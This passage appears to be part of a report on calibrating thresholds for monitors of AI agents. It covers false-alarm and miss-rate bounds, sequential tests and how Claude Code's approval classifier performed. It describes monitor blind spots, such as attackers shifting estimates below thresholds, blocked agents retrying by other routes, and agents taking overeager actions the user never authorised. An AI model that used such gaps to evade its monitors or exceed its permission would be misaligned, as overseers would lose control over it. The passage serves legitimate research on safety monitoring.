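The 4.95 percent in the example is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. The operator has only one set, and the safe cases in it may happen to score lower than usual, which makes the threshold too low. With 100 cases, about 44 percent of calibration sets give a threshold whose actual false-positive rate is above 5 percent.

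The upper-confidence-bound method, from *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), reduces this risk. The operator chooses a second number, δ, and requires the true error rate to exceed α for at most a share δ of calibration sets. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) explains that the error rate at any given threshold is fixed, and that the randomness comes from the calibration set used to pick the threshold.

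For each candidate threshold, the operator counts the false alarms *k* among the *n* safe cases, then finds the true false-alarm rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer would be exactly δ. This rate is the upper bound, and the operator uses the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α. The 2021 paper gives several formulas for the bound and recommends the exact binomial one whenever the outcome is simply right or wrong, as it is for an alarm. Tong and colleagues use the same binomial calculation to choose which of the ranked safe scores to use as the threshold.

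Gao used this method with δ at 5 percent and 100 safe cases for the AgentDojo monitor. The table compares the three methods for a sample of that size and a 5 percent limit, assuming independent cases and no tied scores.

| Method | False alarms accepted among 100 safe cases | Average true false-positive rate | Calibration sets that lead to a rate above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quantile | 5 | 5.9% | 62% |
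| Conformal risk control | 4 | 5.0% | 44% |
| Upper confidence bound | 1 | 2.0% | 4% |

The stronger guarantee requires a higher threshold, which misses more unsafe actions. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* suggests using the upper confidence bound where a single violation is serious and there is enough data. A guarantee that holds on average may be enough for a company that calibrates hundreds of monitors separately, since their errors will partly cancel out. An operator who sets one shutdown threshold for one important system has no other monitors to offset an error.

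### How many safe cases are enough

Each method has a minimum sample size, below which even a threshold above every safe score fails the test. For conformal risk control, setting *k* to zero gives 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ α, so *n* must be at least 1/α − 1. For the upper confidence bound, the chance of no false alarms in *n* cases must be at most δ when the true rate is α, so (1 − α)^*n* ≤ δ, or *n* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

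| Limit on the false-positive rate | Conformal risk control | Upper confidence bound, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives nearly the same minimum as a condition of its theorem, α − (1 − α)/*n* > 0, so a 1 percent limit requires more than 99 cases. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the high-confidence method requires a minimum number of safe cases held back to choose the threshold, but no minimum amount of training data.

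At the minimum size, the monitor must raise no false alarms on the calibration set, so one unusual safe case with a very high score determines the threshold. At a 1 percent limit and 95 percent confidence, an operator needs 473 cases to accept one false alarm and 628 to accept two. With 10,000 safe actions, the number Anthropic took from its employees' sessions, the choice of method makes little difference, since conformal risk control would allow 99 false alarms and the upper confidence bound would allow 83.

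Gao also tested a monitor for an agent that operates a business website, but had only 23 independent safe cases for calibration. A 10 percent limit needs at least 29, so the trigger stayed off. Gao did not count the resulting absence of false alarms as a success. Conformal risk control could have set a threshold from the same 23 cases for either a 5 or a 10 percent limit, but with the weaker guarantee.

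Some bounds need far more data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) adds a margin of √(log(2/δ)/(2*n*)) to the target rate. At 95 percent confidence, this margin alone exceeds 1 percent until the operator has 18,445 safe cases, compared with 299 for the exact method. The inequality behind the margin covers every possible threshold at once, which helps an operator examine the whole curve but takes more data than necessary to set a single threshold.

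### Limiting misses takes unsafe cases

None of these calculations shows how many unsafe actions a monitor will miss. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* states this explicitly, and Gao's monitor had a valid limit on false alarms but caught none of 38 unsafe cases.

To limit misses, the operator applies the same methods to labelled unsafe cases. With *m* such cases and a limit β on the miss rate, an operator using conformal risk control chooses the highest threshold for which (misses + 1)/(*m* + 1) is at most β. (*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* reverses the score, so there it is the lowest threshold.) The table of sample sizes still applies, but the sizes now refer to unsafe cases. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, an operator would have to label about three million actions to find 299 unsafe ones. Labelling only the actions that set off an alarm would take much less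 work, but it would leave out the misses.

Even if Anthropic's monitor had caught all 52 real dangerous actions in its test, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its miss rate would still have been 5.6 percent.

Developers therefore often invent unsafe cases. An operator can easily generate 3,000 and calculate a low upper bound on the miss rate, but the bound applies only to attacks that resemble the invented ones. Anthropic's miss rate was about three times as high on real cases as on invented ones, so a bound from the invented set could have been far too low for real cases. A larger invented set would not fix this failure of exchangeability.

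### When the two limits conflict

A limit on false alarms sets a minimum for the threshold, and a limit on misses sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no single threshold can satisfy both limits.

In a simulated example from Tong and colleagues, a monitor's scores average 0 for safe cases and 2 for unsafe cases, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The area under the ROC curve is 0.92, which most researchers would consider good. Keeping false alarms to 5 percent requires a threshold of at least 1.64, so the monitor misses at least 36 percent of unsafe cases. To keep misses to 5 percent, the threshold can be no higher than 0.36, and the monitor then flags at least 36 percent of safe cases.

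The operator could use both thresholds, allowing actions that score below 0.36, stopping the agent at 1.64 or above, and sending everything in between to a person. Only 5 percent of unsafe actions would then be allowed without review, and only 5 percent of safe ones would cause an automatic stop. But the reviewer would have to check about 31 percent of both safe and unsafe actions. The 5 percent error rates cover only automatic decisions, so every unsafe action the reviewer approves adds to the misses.

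A better score narrows the gap, which in this example disappears when the two averages are about 3.3 standard deviations apart (an area under the curve of 0.99).

A small calibration set makes the conflict worse, since the safety margin raises the minimum threshold for false alarms and lowers the maximum for misses. Gao's results help distinguish this problem from a weak score. He required each monitor to catch 80 percent of target cases at false-alarm limits of both 5 and 10 percent. One monitor, which looked for high-stakes requests, had only 69 safe calibration cases, so at the 5 percent limit its threshold had to produce no false alarms among them. In the test it raised false alarms on 0.7 percent of safe cases and caught 64 percent of the targets. Its false-alarm rate was far enough below the limit to allow a lower threshold, which more calibration data might have justified.

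A monitor that predicted whether a model would refuse a request was calibrated on 372 cases and caught 72 percent of refusals at the 5 percent false-positive limit. Dropping the confidence margin raised detection to only 75 percent, so the monitor's score was the main obstacle to meeting the detection requirement. At the 10 percent limit, dropping the margin raised detection from 78 to 81 percent, just above the requirement, but the actual false-positive rate rose to 11.4 percent.

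Coarse scores cause a related problem because the threshold has to include or exclude every case with the same score. If eight of 100 safe cases share the highest score, a monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm limit can't raise any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a monitor that warns when an agent's task is likely to fail, assigns each partial run to one of a limited number of risk states. With a 10 percent false-alarm limit, it raised no alerts in 25 of 48 experimental runs because successful tasks reached the highest-risk state too often. It did better on one benchmark, where one configuration caught 84 percent of failures with 8.8 percent false alarms. An earlier version of the analysis compared scores at too low a numerical precision and counted tied scores as over the threshold, which inflated both the false-alarm rate and recall in several runs.

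### Wrong labels, related cases and reused tests

The formulas treat every label as correct. Suppose an operator has 1,000 cases labelled safe and sets a 1 percent limit on false alarms. Conformal risk control then allows nine false alarms among those cases. If ten of the cases are really unsafe and have the ten highest scores, the threshold ends up above every case that is actually safe. The false alarm rate stays well below the limit, but the monitor misses attacks that a lower threshold would have caught. Harmless actions mislabelled as unsafe have the opposite effect. They tend to have low scores, so they lower the threshold until the monitor flags large amounts of ordinary work.

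Mistakes like these are likely when even human reviewers agree only moderately about which agent actions are safe, as in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. Labelling is easier when there is an answer key, which there isn't for an action like deleting a branch. For mathematics problems, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* got its labels from OpenAI's o3-mini, which compared each final answer with the correct one.

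Actions from the same session tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of independent actions. In the extreme case, every action in a session gets the same score, and 299 safe actions from ten sessions amount to ten observations. If there are no false alarms, the correct upper bound on the false-alarm rate is then 26 percent instead of 1 percent. Gao treats ten attempts at the same task as one unit and uses the highest score among the safe attempts. The resulting limit applies to the chance that at least one of a task's safe attempts sets off an alarm, not to the false-alarm rate per action.

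Gao also notes that exchangeability is enough for the average bound, but the high-confidence bound needs independent cases. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of monitors that compare texts, used 192 legitimate test replies from 24 request templates. To account for this grouping, it calculated its error margins by resampling whole templates instead of single replies.

Even when an overall limit on false alarms is valid, the rate can be high for some users. One of Gao's text-based monitors raised false alarms on 2.7 percent of cases overall but on 14.3 percent of those involving the workplace chat program Slack. An operator who wants a limit for each group needs enough safe cases from each one.

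Choosing the threshold on the test set also invalidates the guarantee. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a monitor, each with a true false-positive rate of 2 percent, on the same 100 safe cases. If their errors are independent, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one version will show no false alarms. A developer who picks that version will report a false-positive rate of 0 percent, although its true rate is still 2 percent.

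The remedy is to fix the rule first and use the test set once. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* set its rule before collecting any data: the threshold could fire on at most three of 192 legitimate calibration replies. That kept the observed false-alarm rate below 2 percent, but the threshold is still a plain quantile. If the replies were independent, the true rate could be as high as 4 percent at 95 percent confidence. Gao locked his thresholds before the test and kept failed runs in the results. His AgentDojo threshold was meant to limit false alarms to 10 percent, but it raised them on 18.7 percent of test cases. Chance could not easily explain that gap, which suggests that the test cases differed from the calibration cases.

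### Thresholds set by hand or on a few cases

Many developers choose a threshold by trying a few values and keeping one that seems reasonable. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) show in *CRiDiT* how this can go wrong. Their chatbot estimates how trustworthy it is and how much the user trusts it, both from 0 to 1. When the gap between the two exceeds a threshold, the chatbot is supposed to respond with a warning or a corrective prompt. After a pilot, they set the threshold at 0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial tasks and 0.08 for hiring, with lower values for riskier work.

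Fifteen people then used the chatbot for 144 steps in total. The configured thresholds would have triggered a response on 103 of them, or 71.5 percent. The median gap was 0.148, about twice the thresholds. The gaps were large partly because the system began with a trust estimate of 0.925 for itself, taken from the model's score on a general knowledge test, while the users' initial trust was between 0.54 and 0.746. Every session therefore started with a gap of at least 0.179.

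The thresholds also failed to make the system more sensitive to risk. Legal tasks had the strictest threshold but the lowest trigger rate, because their gaps were smaller. The rate was 64 percent for legal tasks, 69.4 percent for hiring and 82.2 percent for finance. Ding and colleagues recommend tying the trigger to the observed distribution of gaps or to the uncertainty in the estimates. In their data, a threshold of 0.30 would have fired on 9 percent of steps. Setting the trigger this way would control how often the system responds, but not whether it responds at the right time. Nobody labelled which steps needed a response, so the 71.5 percent trigger rate can't be read as a false-positive rate.

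*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) did check its threshold against safe cases. Its monitor learns from recorded runs how a system moves between simplified states, such as "stove on, robot out of the kitchen". It then estimates the probability that the system will stay safe and intervenes when this falls below a limit. Subtracting that probability from 1 gives a suspicion score, so the paper's limit of 0.3 becomes a suspicion threshold of 0.7. The table shows the false-positive rate in simulated driving and, separately, the results of stopping a household agent at the same thresholds.

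| Suspicion threshold | False positives in safe driving | Household tasks with unsafe outcomes | Household tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| 0.1 | – | 2.6% | 10.4% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the monitor also warned before every violation in the driving tests, but some warnings came very late. In one scenario, it gave 0.01 seconds' notice at 0.7 and 15.15 seconds at 0.3. The 0.7 threshold was a poor choice for the household agent, which still had an unsafe outcome in 29.2 percent of tasks. Changing the response helped more than changing the threshold. When the monitor warned the agent at a threshold of 0.1 and let it reconsider instead of stopping it, unsafe outcomes fell to 14.1 percent and the agent completed 47.7 percent of its tasks.

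The 0 percent figure is also weak evidence. Wang and colleagues collected their safe driving runs from six scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent case, no false alarms in six cases is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. They also used these runs to compare the three thresholds, so the result does not come from a separate test. The monitor's probabilities are uncertain too, because it learned each scenario from 30 runs, while the formal guarantee that Wang and colleagues consider practical for driving requires between 185 and 1,016. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5 percent, they would need at least 59 new, independent safe drives with no alarms.

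## Controlled experiments: monitors that check an agent repeatedly

An agent's monitor usually scores every action, so a single session gives it hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose the trigger fires on 0.1 percent of safe actions and its errors are independent. The probability that a safe session of *n* actions passes without an alarm is then 0.999^*n*, which is about 61 percent for 500 actions. If every alarm stops the agent, the other 39 percent of safe sessions are interrupted.

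False alarms tend to cluster in practice, because an unusual but harmless task looks unusual at every step. If 0.1 percent of safe actions trigger a false alarm, the share of safe 500-action sessions with at least one could be anywhere from 0.1 percent (if every action in those sessions triggers one) to 50 percent (if no session has more than one). An operator therefore can't predict how often sessions will stop from the rate per action alone.

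Setting a stricter false-alarm limit for each action is a wasteful way to reduce false alarms across a session. If errors were independent, keeping false alarms to 5 percent of 500-action sessions would require a limit of about 0.01 percent per action. Even conformal risk control needs nearly 10,000 independent safe actions to set a threshold that strict.

### Calibrating on the worst score of a session

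A session sets off an alarm exactly when its highest score reaches the threshold. The operator can therefore record the highest score in each safe calibration session and apply the earlier calibration formulas to those maximums. Each session counts as one case, so the actions within it can depend on each other in any way. The minimum sample sizes given earlier apply to safe sessions instead of safe actions.

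The calibration sessions have to be about as long as the sessions in deployment, since a longer session has more chances to produce a high score. If errors are independent, a threshold that stops 5 percent of safe 100-action sessions will stop 23 percent of safe 500-action sessions.

If a monitor uses one threshold for a whole session, that threshold must be above the highest risk score that safe behavior produces, or it will cause false alarms. A robot's risk score may rise while it grasps an object, even when the task is going well. A threshold high enough to allow for this may miss problems that occur while the arm is only moving through the air.

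### Thresholds that change during a run

Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, tested robot monitors whose thresholds follow the normal course of a task. Their system has a detector, which scores the current camera image, and a predictor, which scores the state the robot's next planned movements would probably lead to. They calibrated both on successful runs.

The simpler of their two methods is pointwise. At each point in the task, it takes the scores of all successful runs and sets the threshold at their 1 − α quantile. This repeats the original mistake, because each point has its own chance of a false alarm. The other method calibrates over whole runs:

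1. Use about 30 percent of the successful runs to calculate the average score μ_*t* at each point *t*, and a width *m_t* that reflects how much scores normally vary there.
2. In each remaining run, find the largest value of (score − μ_*t*)/*m_t* at any point.
3. Take the 1 − α quantile of those largest values, *q*, and set the threshold at μ_*t* + *q* × *m_t*.

Liu and colleagues compared the methods on simulated household tasks, averaging over limits from 5 to 25 percent. When the detector monitored OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, pointwise thresholds raised the first alarm 15 percent of the way through a failing run on average, compared with 45 percent for whole-run thresholds. These averages count a missed failure as an alarm at the very end of the run. But balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs left alone, was only 62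 percent for pointwise thresholds and 74 percent for whole-run thresholds. Together, the pointwise figures imply false alarms on more than 60 percent of successful runs, so much of the apparent speed came from raising alarms on most runs, whether or not they were failing. The differences were smaller with a second robot model, π0. Pointwise thresholds reached 79 percent balanced accuracy and raised the first alarm 32 percent of the way through the run, compared with 84 percent and 47 percent for whole-run thresholds.

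These thresholds follow a task's progress, but a run's length isn't known in advance, so Liu and colleagues used the average length of the successful calibration runs. Thresholds tied to the raw time step did worse for OpenVLA, with a balanced accuracy of 65 percent under whole-run calibration. None of the variants compared kept the threshold constant, so the results don't show how much a moving threshold improves on a fixed one.

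Combining monitors creates more chances of a false alarm. ReAP raises an alarm when either the detector or the predictor crosses its threshold, so the pair's false alarm rate could reach 2α even if each kept its own to α. In one test at a nominal false alarm rate of 15 percent, the detector fired on 14 of 75 successful OpenVLA runs and the predictor on 13. Both rates are slightly above 15 percent, which is unsurprising because *q* is a plain quantile. At least one of the two fired on 21 successful runs, or 28 percent, and on 62 of 75 failed runs. Requiring both to fire cut the false alarms to six but caught only 41 failures.

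### Adding up the evidence

All these rules apply to each score separately, so ten mildly suspicious actions in a row count for no more than one. Sequential tests combine the scores. After each check, the monitor calculates a ratio *r_t*, which is the likelihood of the new score in an unsafe session divided by its likelihood in a safe one, both given the earlier scores.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, developed in the 1940s, multiplies the ratios together and stops when the product is high enough to declare the session unsafe or low enough to declare it safe. This product is an example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and has an expected value of at most 1 while the session is safe. A gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, and the same limit applies to an e-process in a safe session. This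 result, Ville's inequality, means that a monitor that raises an alarm at 20 can check after every action and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over a safe session.

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", tests for a change partway through. It adds the logarithms of the ratios but resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative.

| Rule | Update after each check | When it stops | What the threshold limits |
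|---|---|---|---|
| Session maximum | Keep the highest score so far | Maximum ≥ threshold | Share of safe sessions with any alarm |
| Sequential probability ratio test | *L_t* = *L*_(*t*−1) × *r_t*, from 1 | Alarm at (1 − β)/α, all-clear at β/(1 − α) | False-alarm rate α and miss rate β, approximately |
| E-process (ratio form) | *M_t* = *M*_(*t*−1) × *r_t*, from 1 | *M_t* ≥ 1/α | Chance α of ever raising a false alarm |
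| CUSUM | *S_t* = max(0, *S*_(*t*−1) + log *r_t*), from 0 | *S_t* ≥ *h* | Average time to a false alarm |

Suppose a crude check flags 2 percent of actions in safe sessions and 20 percent in unsafe ones, independently. If every flag raised an alarm, practically every safe session of 500 actions would have a false alarm. A sequential test instead tracks the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the results so far are in an unsafe session than in a safe one. The ratio starts at 1, and each flag multiplies it by 10 while each unflagged action multiplies it by about 0.82. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate and a 10 percent miss rate, Wald's test raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 18 and clears the session when it falls to about 0.105. At the start of a session, two flags in a row are enough for an alarm, and 12 unflagged actions in a row are enough for an all-clear.

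That all-clear is a problem if an agent can start out safe and become unsafe later, perhaps after reading a web page with hostile instructions. An e-process never clears a session, but evidence for safety builds up and delays a later alarm. After 100 safe actions with the expected two flags, the product has fallen to about 0.0000002, and it would take eight flags in a row to raise it to 20. If the agent became unsafe at that point, the alarm would take about 65 actions on average, compared with 13 if it had been unsafe from the start.

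CUSUM discards old evidence that the agent was safe. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to decide when a model has reasoned long enough, and gives the standard rule for the threshold: setting *h* to log γ makes the average time to a false alarm at least γ checks. The chance of a false alarm within *n* checks is at most *n*/γ, so in the example, a γ of 10,000 keeps false alarms to at most 5 percent of 500-action sessions. CUSUM then takes about 30 actions to detect the change, whenever it happens. The e-process takes more than twice as long if the change comes after 100 safe actions, but less than half as long if the session is unsafe from the beginning.

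Raising γ to 100,000 makes false alarms ten times rarer and adds only about eight actions to the delay. The added delay depends on how different safe and unsafe scores are, since the total delay is roughly *h* divided by the average evidence from each unsafe action. A weaker check would add a much longer delay for the same reduction in false alarms.

Experiments also show that adding up scores can shorten the delay before an alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looked for the point where a language model starts inventing facts. At the same false-alarm rate, a trained version of CUSUM took an average of 11 to 13 tokens (pieces of words) to raise the alarm, compared with 31 for a method that judged tokens one at a time. These averages cover only the inventions that each method caught. They are also far above the theoretical minimum of about 1.3 tokens at a 1 percent false-alarm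 rate.

Many developers don't know the two likelihoods. They can instead use a simpler CUSUM, which subtracts the normal average score and a small allowance from each new score and adds up what remains. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) applies this method to groups of agents. If safe actions average 20 out of 100, unsafe actions average 60 and the allowance is 10, the total grows by about 30 per unsafe action. It reaches a threshold of 150 after about five unsafe actions and a threshold of 300 after about ten.

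The textbook CUSUM guarantee assumes independent scores, which agents rarely produce. An operator can still use the CUSUM total as the score and calibrate its threshold on the highest total in each safe session. The operator can then no longer use the formula for *h*, but keeps the faster detection of slow changes.

Accumulating evidence over several actions can't help when one action does all the damage. At PocketOS a single command deleted the database, so a rule that waited for a second flag would not have prevented the deletion. Operators can keep a separate, immediate trigger for irreversible actions and use CUSUM for gradual misbehaviour. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) pairs CUSUM with a milder response, returning the agent to a saved checkpoint before it delivers its answer.

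### Single thresholds against accumulated evidence

In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) built an e-process for agents from an existing monitor's scores. For each step, they trained a small classifier to estimate the chance that the run would end in a correct answer, given all the scores so far. Dividing the resulting odds of failure by the overall odds of failure gives the likelihood ratio for the run up to that step.

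The estimated ratio is only approximately an e-process, so the 1/α threshold loses its guarantee. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore also used the upper-confidence-bound method to calibrate a threshold from the highest ratio reached in each successful run. They divided the error allowance between α and δ, so an overall limit of 5 percent requires at least 116 successful runs. These runs must be separate from those used to train the classifiers.

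They tested the method on mathematics and question-answering tasks, where a failure was a wrong answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, they set a 40 percent false-alarm limit:

| Rule on HotpotQA | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated score, cut off at 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated e-process, variant of the 1/α threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated e-process, calibrated threshold | 31% | 78% |
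| Single calibrated threshold on the score | 12% | 36% |

The calibrated e-process caught more than twice as many failures as the single calibrated threshold. Coarse scores probably account for part of that gap. The monitor was a language model that wrote its probability as text, so many runs may have tied on their worst score. That would explain why the single threshold's false-alarm rate was so far below the limit.

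On MATH, a set of competition problems, the method took 5.5 steps on average to stop a failing run at a 30 percent limit, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. Stopping early also lost correct answers. At one setting, the agent used 16 percent fewer tokens but gave 14 percent fewer correct answers. The alternatives saved less than 2 percent of tokens at similar accuracy.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* reached a less favourable conclusion about the added complexity. It tested two versions of e-valuator, one using the 1/α threshold and the other the calibrated threshold, against single thresholds set by conformal risk control and by the upper confidence bound. All four methods used the same scores and calibration data.

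In the mathematics test, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 90 percent of its MATH problems correctly and Mistral-7B answered 26 percent. The monitors used scores from a process reward model, which is trained to judge each step of a solution. The single thresholds were competitive with the e-valuators. The one set by the upper confidence bound caught about as many wrong answers as the calibrated e-valuator. The single thresholds raised their alarms about halfway through the solution, much earlier than the e-valuators. The e-valuator with the 1/α threshold caught the most wrong answers when the false-alarm limit was strict, but on Mistral's answers it exceeded the limit at both 5 and 10 percent.

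The safety tests used two other data sets. One contained conversations in which people tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, scored by the general-purpose safety classifier Llama Guard. The calibrated e-valuator had the highest detection rate on these conversations, though no method reached 80 percent. The other data set, FineHarm, contained single exchanges, scored by a classifier that its developers had trained to detect harm token by token. The single thresholds performed best on FineHarm, detecting nearly all harmful outputs. The single thresholds also raised alarms earlier on both data sets. Every method stayed within its false-alarm limit.

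The two papers disagree about which approach is faster, perhaps partly because they measure delay differently. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* averages delay only over the failures a monitor catches. In a hypothetical set of ten failing runs, each ten steps long, monitor A catches five at step 4, while monitor B catches the same five at step 4 and four more at step 9. Among caught failures, the average alarm comes at step 4 for A and about step 6 for B, so A looks faster. Counting each missed failure as an alarm at step 10 changes the averages to 7.0 for A and 6.6 for B, so B looks faster. B looks slower on the first measure only because it also catches harder cases. A fair comparison therefore has to include the share of failures caught as well as the delay.

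The choice of score mattered more than the choice of rule. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* repeated the Mistral test with a score that takes almost no extra computation, the lowest probability the model assigned to any token it wrote in each step. Under all four rules, near a 30 percent false-alarm limit, monitors using the process reward model caught over 90 percent of wrong answers, while those using token probabilities caught about half. A developer with a weak score will probably gain more from improving it than from adopting a sequential test.

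Single thresholds are also easier to maintain than E-valuator, which needs a classifier for every step and therefore enough calibration runs that reach each step. However, a single threshold doesn't account for any pattern in the order of the scores.

### When a rejection changes the next score

Calibrating on recorded sessions assumes that the monitor's own decisions don't affect later scores. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, found a case where they did. Their monitor protects an agent that schedules machine maintenance. At each check, a model reads a window of recent sensor data and estimates how many more operating cycles an engine will last. That number should never rise, and should fall by no more than one per cycle. The monitor's score mainly measures how far a new estimate departs from this pattern, based on a history of the last *k* estimates the monitor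 accepted. If the score is too high, the monitor sends the case to a person and leaves the estimate out of the history.

Arunkumar and colleagues first calibrated the threshold on individual windows, aiming to send 5 percent of clean windows to a person. In operation on a turbofan engine benchmark, with *k* = 5, the monitor sent 14.0 percent, including about a third or more of the windows from at least a tenth of the engines. The calibration had assumed that every earlier window was accepted, but the running monitor did not add rejected windows to its history. When an engine's estimate had really moved, the monitor therefore compared the next windows with outdated values and rejected them too.

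They corrected this by treating each engine's whole history as one case. They ran the complete monitor on every calibration engine, with all thresholds multiplied by a common factor, and recorded the share of windows it rejected. They then used conformal risk control to pick the smallest factor that kept the expected share within 5 percent. This method requires at least 19 engines. With *k* = 5, the thresholds rose by 40 to 44 percent, and the monitor sent 3.4 percent of clean windows to a person.

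Higher thresholds make it easier for an attacker to tamper with data undetected. In a simulated fleet of machines that ran until they failed, using the longer history (*k* = 30), the correction reduced false escalations from 9.8 to 3.3 percent. But the share of healthy windows in which an attacker could tamper with the sensor data undetected and force unnecessary maintenance rose from 7.6 to 12.3 percent. On the turbofan benchmark, the same history length kept clean escalations to 2.7 percent without any correction, so the operator could avoid the extra exposure there.

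The correction does nothing against an attacker who shifts each estimate by less than the threshold. Every accepted estimate becomes part of the history, so the reference moves with the attack. In the turbofan test with *k* = 30, such an attacker could force unnecessary maintenance in 63.8 percent of healthy windows, and the monitor never caught the attack before the first harmful decision. Updating the reference only at inspections reduced this rate to 48.0 percent when inspections were 25 cycles apart, but raised it to 65.5 percent when they were 50 cycles apart, because the reference was too old. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest treating a long run of small steps in one direction as a warning in itself, which is close to what CUSUM measures.

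### Rare harms and late alarms

Failures were common in these experiments. Mistral got 74 percent of its MATH answers wrong, and half of the OpenVLA test runs failed. If only 1 session in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90 percent of harmful sessions and flags 5 percent of safe ones raises about 560 alarms for each harmful session it catches. Five percent was the strictest false-alarm limit in ReAP's tests. An operator who wanted a limit of 0.1 percent per session would need thousands of safe sessions to set the threshold with high confidence, and a similar number to test it.

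The MATH results show how the rules handle a stream of scores when a model gets a problem wrong, but not how often the rules would catch a different kind of failure, such as an agent leaking data.

Most benchmarks can't show whether an alarm came in time. An alarm halfway through a run is in time if the damage happens at the end, but not if it happened at the second step. *StepSafe* (2026) points out that existing agent-safety data sets label only the outcome of a run, not the step where a monitor should have intervened. *PASTABench* (2026) adds two labels to each run, the first round with a clear sign of risk and the round where harm happens or becomes unavoidable. A useful alarm has to come between these two rounds. For long conversations, *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts an alarm as a detection if it comes within 33 turns of a change, but as an early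 warning only if it also comes before the alarm for falling accuracy.

Liu and colleagues had a language model estimate from recorded images when each robot failure began. On OpenVLA runs, the competing monitor FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP, at 81 percent against 77, but its alarms came later. On average, FIPER's alarms came 49 percent of the run's length after the failure began, while ReAP's came 8 percent before. A third monitor, SAFE-LSTM, raised alarms 10 percent before but caught only about 12 of the 75 failures. The start times are approximate, so small timing differences between monitors mean little, but FIPER's delay of about half a run is too large to dismiss.

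Finally, these experiments mostly score runs in which alarms did not interrupt the agent. In ReAP's tests on real robots, the system recorded its alarms and let the robot continue. When an action is blocked, a deployed agent may try another approach, as Claude Code does, and then act in a situation that the calibration sessions never included.

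## Approval prompts: trials and usage data from coding agents

Claude Code originally required the user's approval before running most commands or editing files. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of those decisions, and Anthropic made this mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The company has published error rates for the classifier and for people answering the same kind of approval prompt.

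### How the two-stage check works

Most actions never reach the classifier. In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, the agent could read and search files freely, and could edit files inside the project folder because the user can review those edits through version control. Users could also write rules that approved particular commands. Auto mode suspended any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one approving every Python command, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the classifier. Everything else went to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

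The first stage outputs a yes or no on whether to block an action, without any reasoning. If the output is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the classifier gets the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and only a second yes blocks the action. The second stage can remove false alarms but can't catch a dangerous action that the first stage let through, so Anthropic tuned the first stage to be overcautious. In Anthropic's test of 10,000 ordinary actions, the second stage cut the number blocked from about 850 to about 40.

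By Anthropic's figures, the first stage was about 11 times as likely to flag a dangerous action as an ordinary one. Together, the two stages were about 210 times as likely to block a dangerous action as an ordinary one. Even so, if 1 in 10,000 actions were dangerous, only about 1 in 50 blocks would be correct. Users can tolerate that because the agent usually has to retry only once after a false block.

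The classifier's input also affects its errors. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (commands and other operations), but not the agent's explanations or the calls' results. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for its own actions, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions. Adding both back made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user authorised. A version that received only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

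### What the March 2026 figures support

The real dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier missed nine of the 52 cases, or 17 percent. With so few cases, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 9 to 30 percent, so the true miss rate could be one in ten or more than one in four. Halving the width of that interval would take about 200 cases.

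Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic data leaks give a much narrower interval, about 4.4 to 7.3 percent, but for only one kind of harm. Later tests gave different miss rates again:

| Test of the classifier | Dangerous cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real overeager actions, March 2026 | 52 | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in a trial with paid testers, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% |
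| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before changes | not published | 12% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after changes | not published | 7% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. Anthropic published no new false-positive rate with these results, so part of the improvement could have come from blocking more actions overall.

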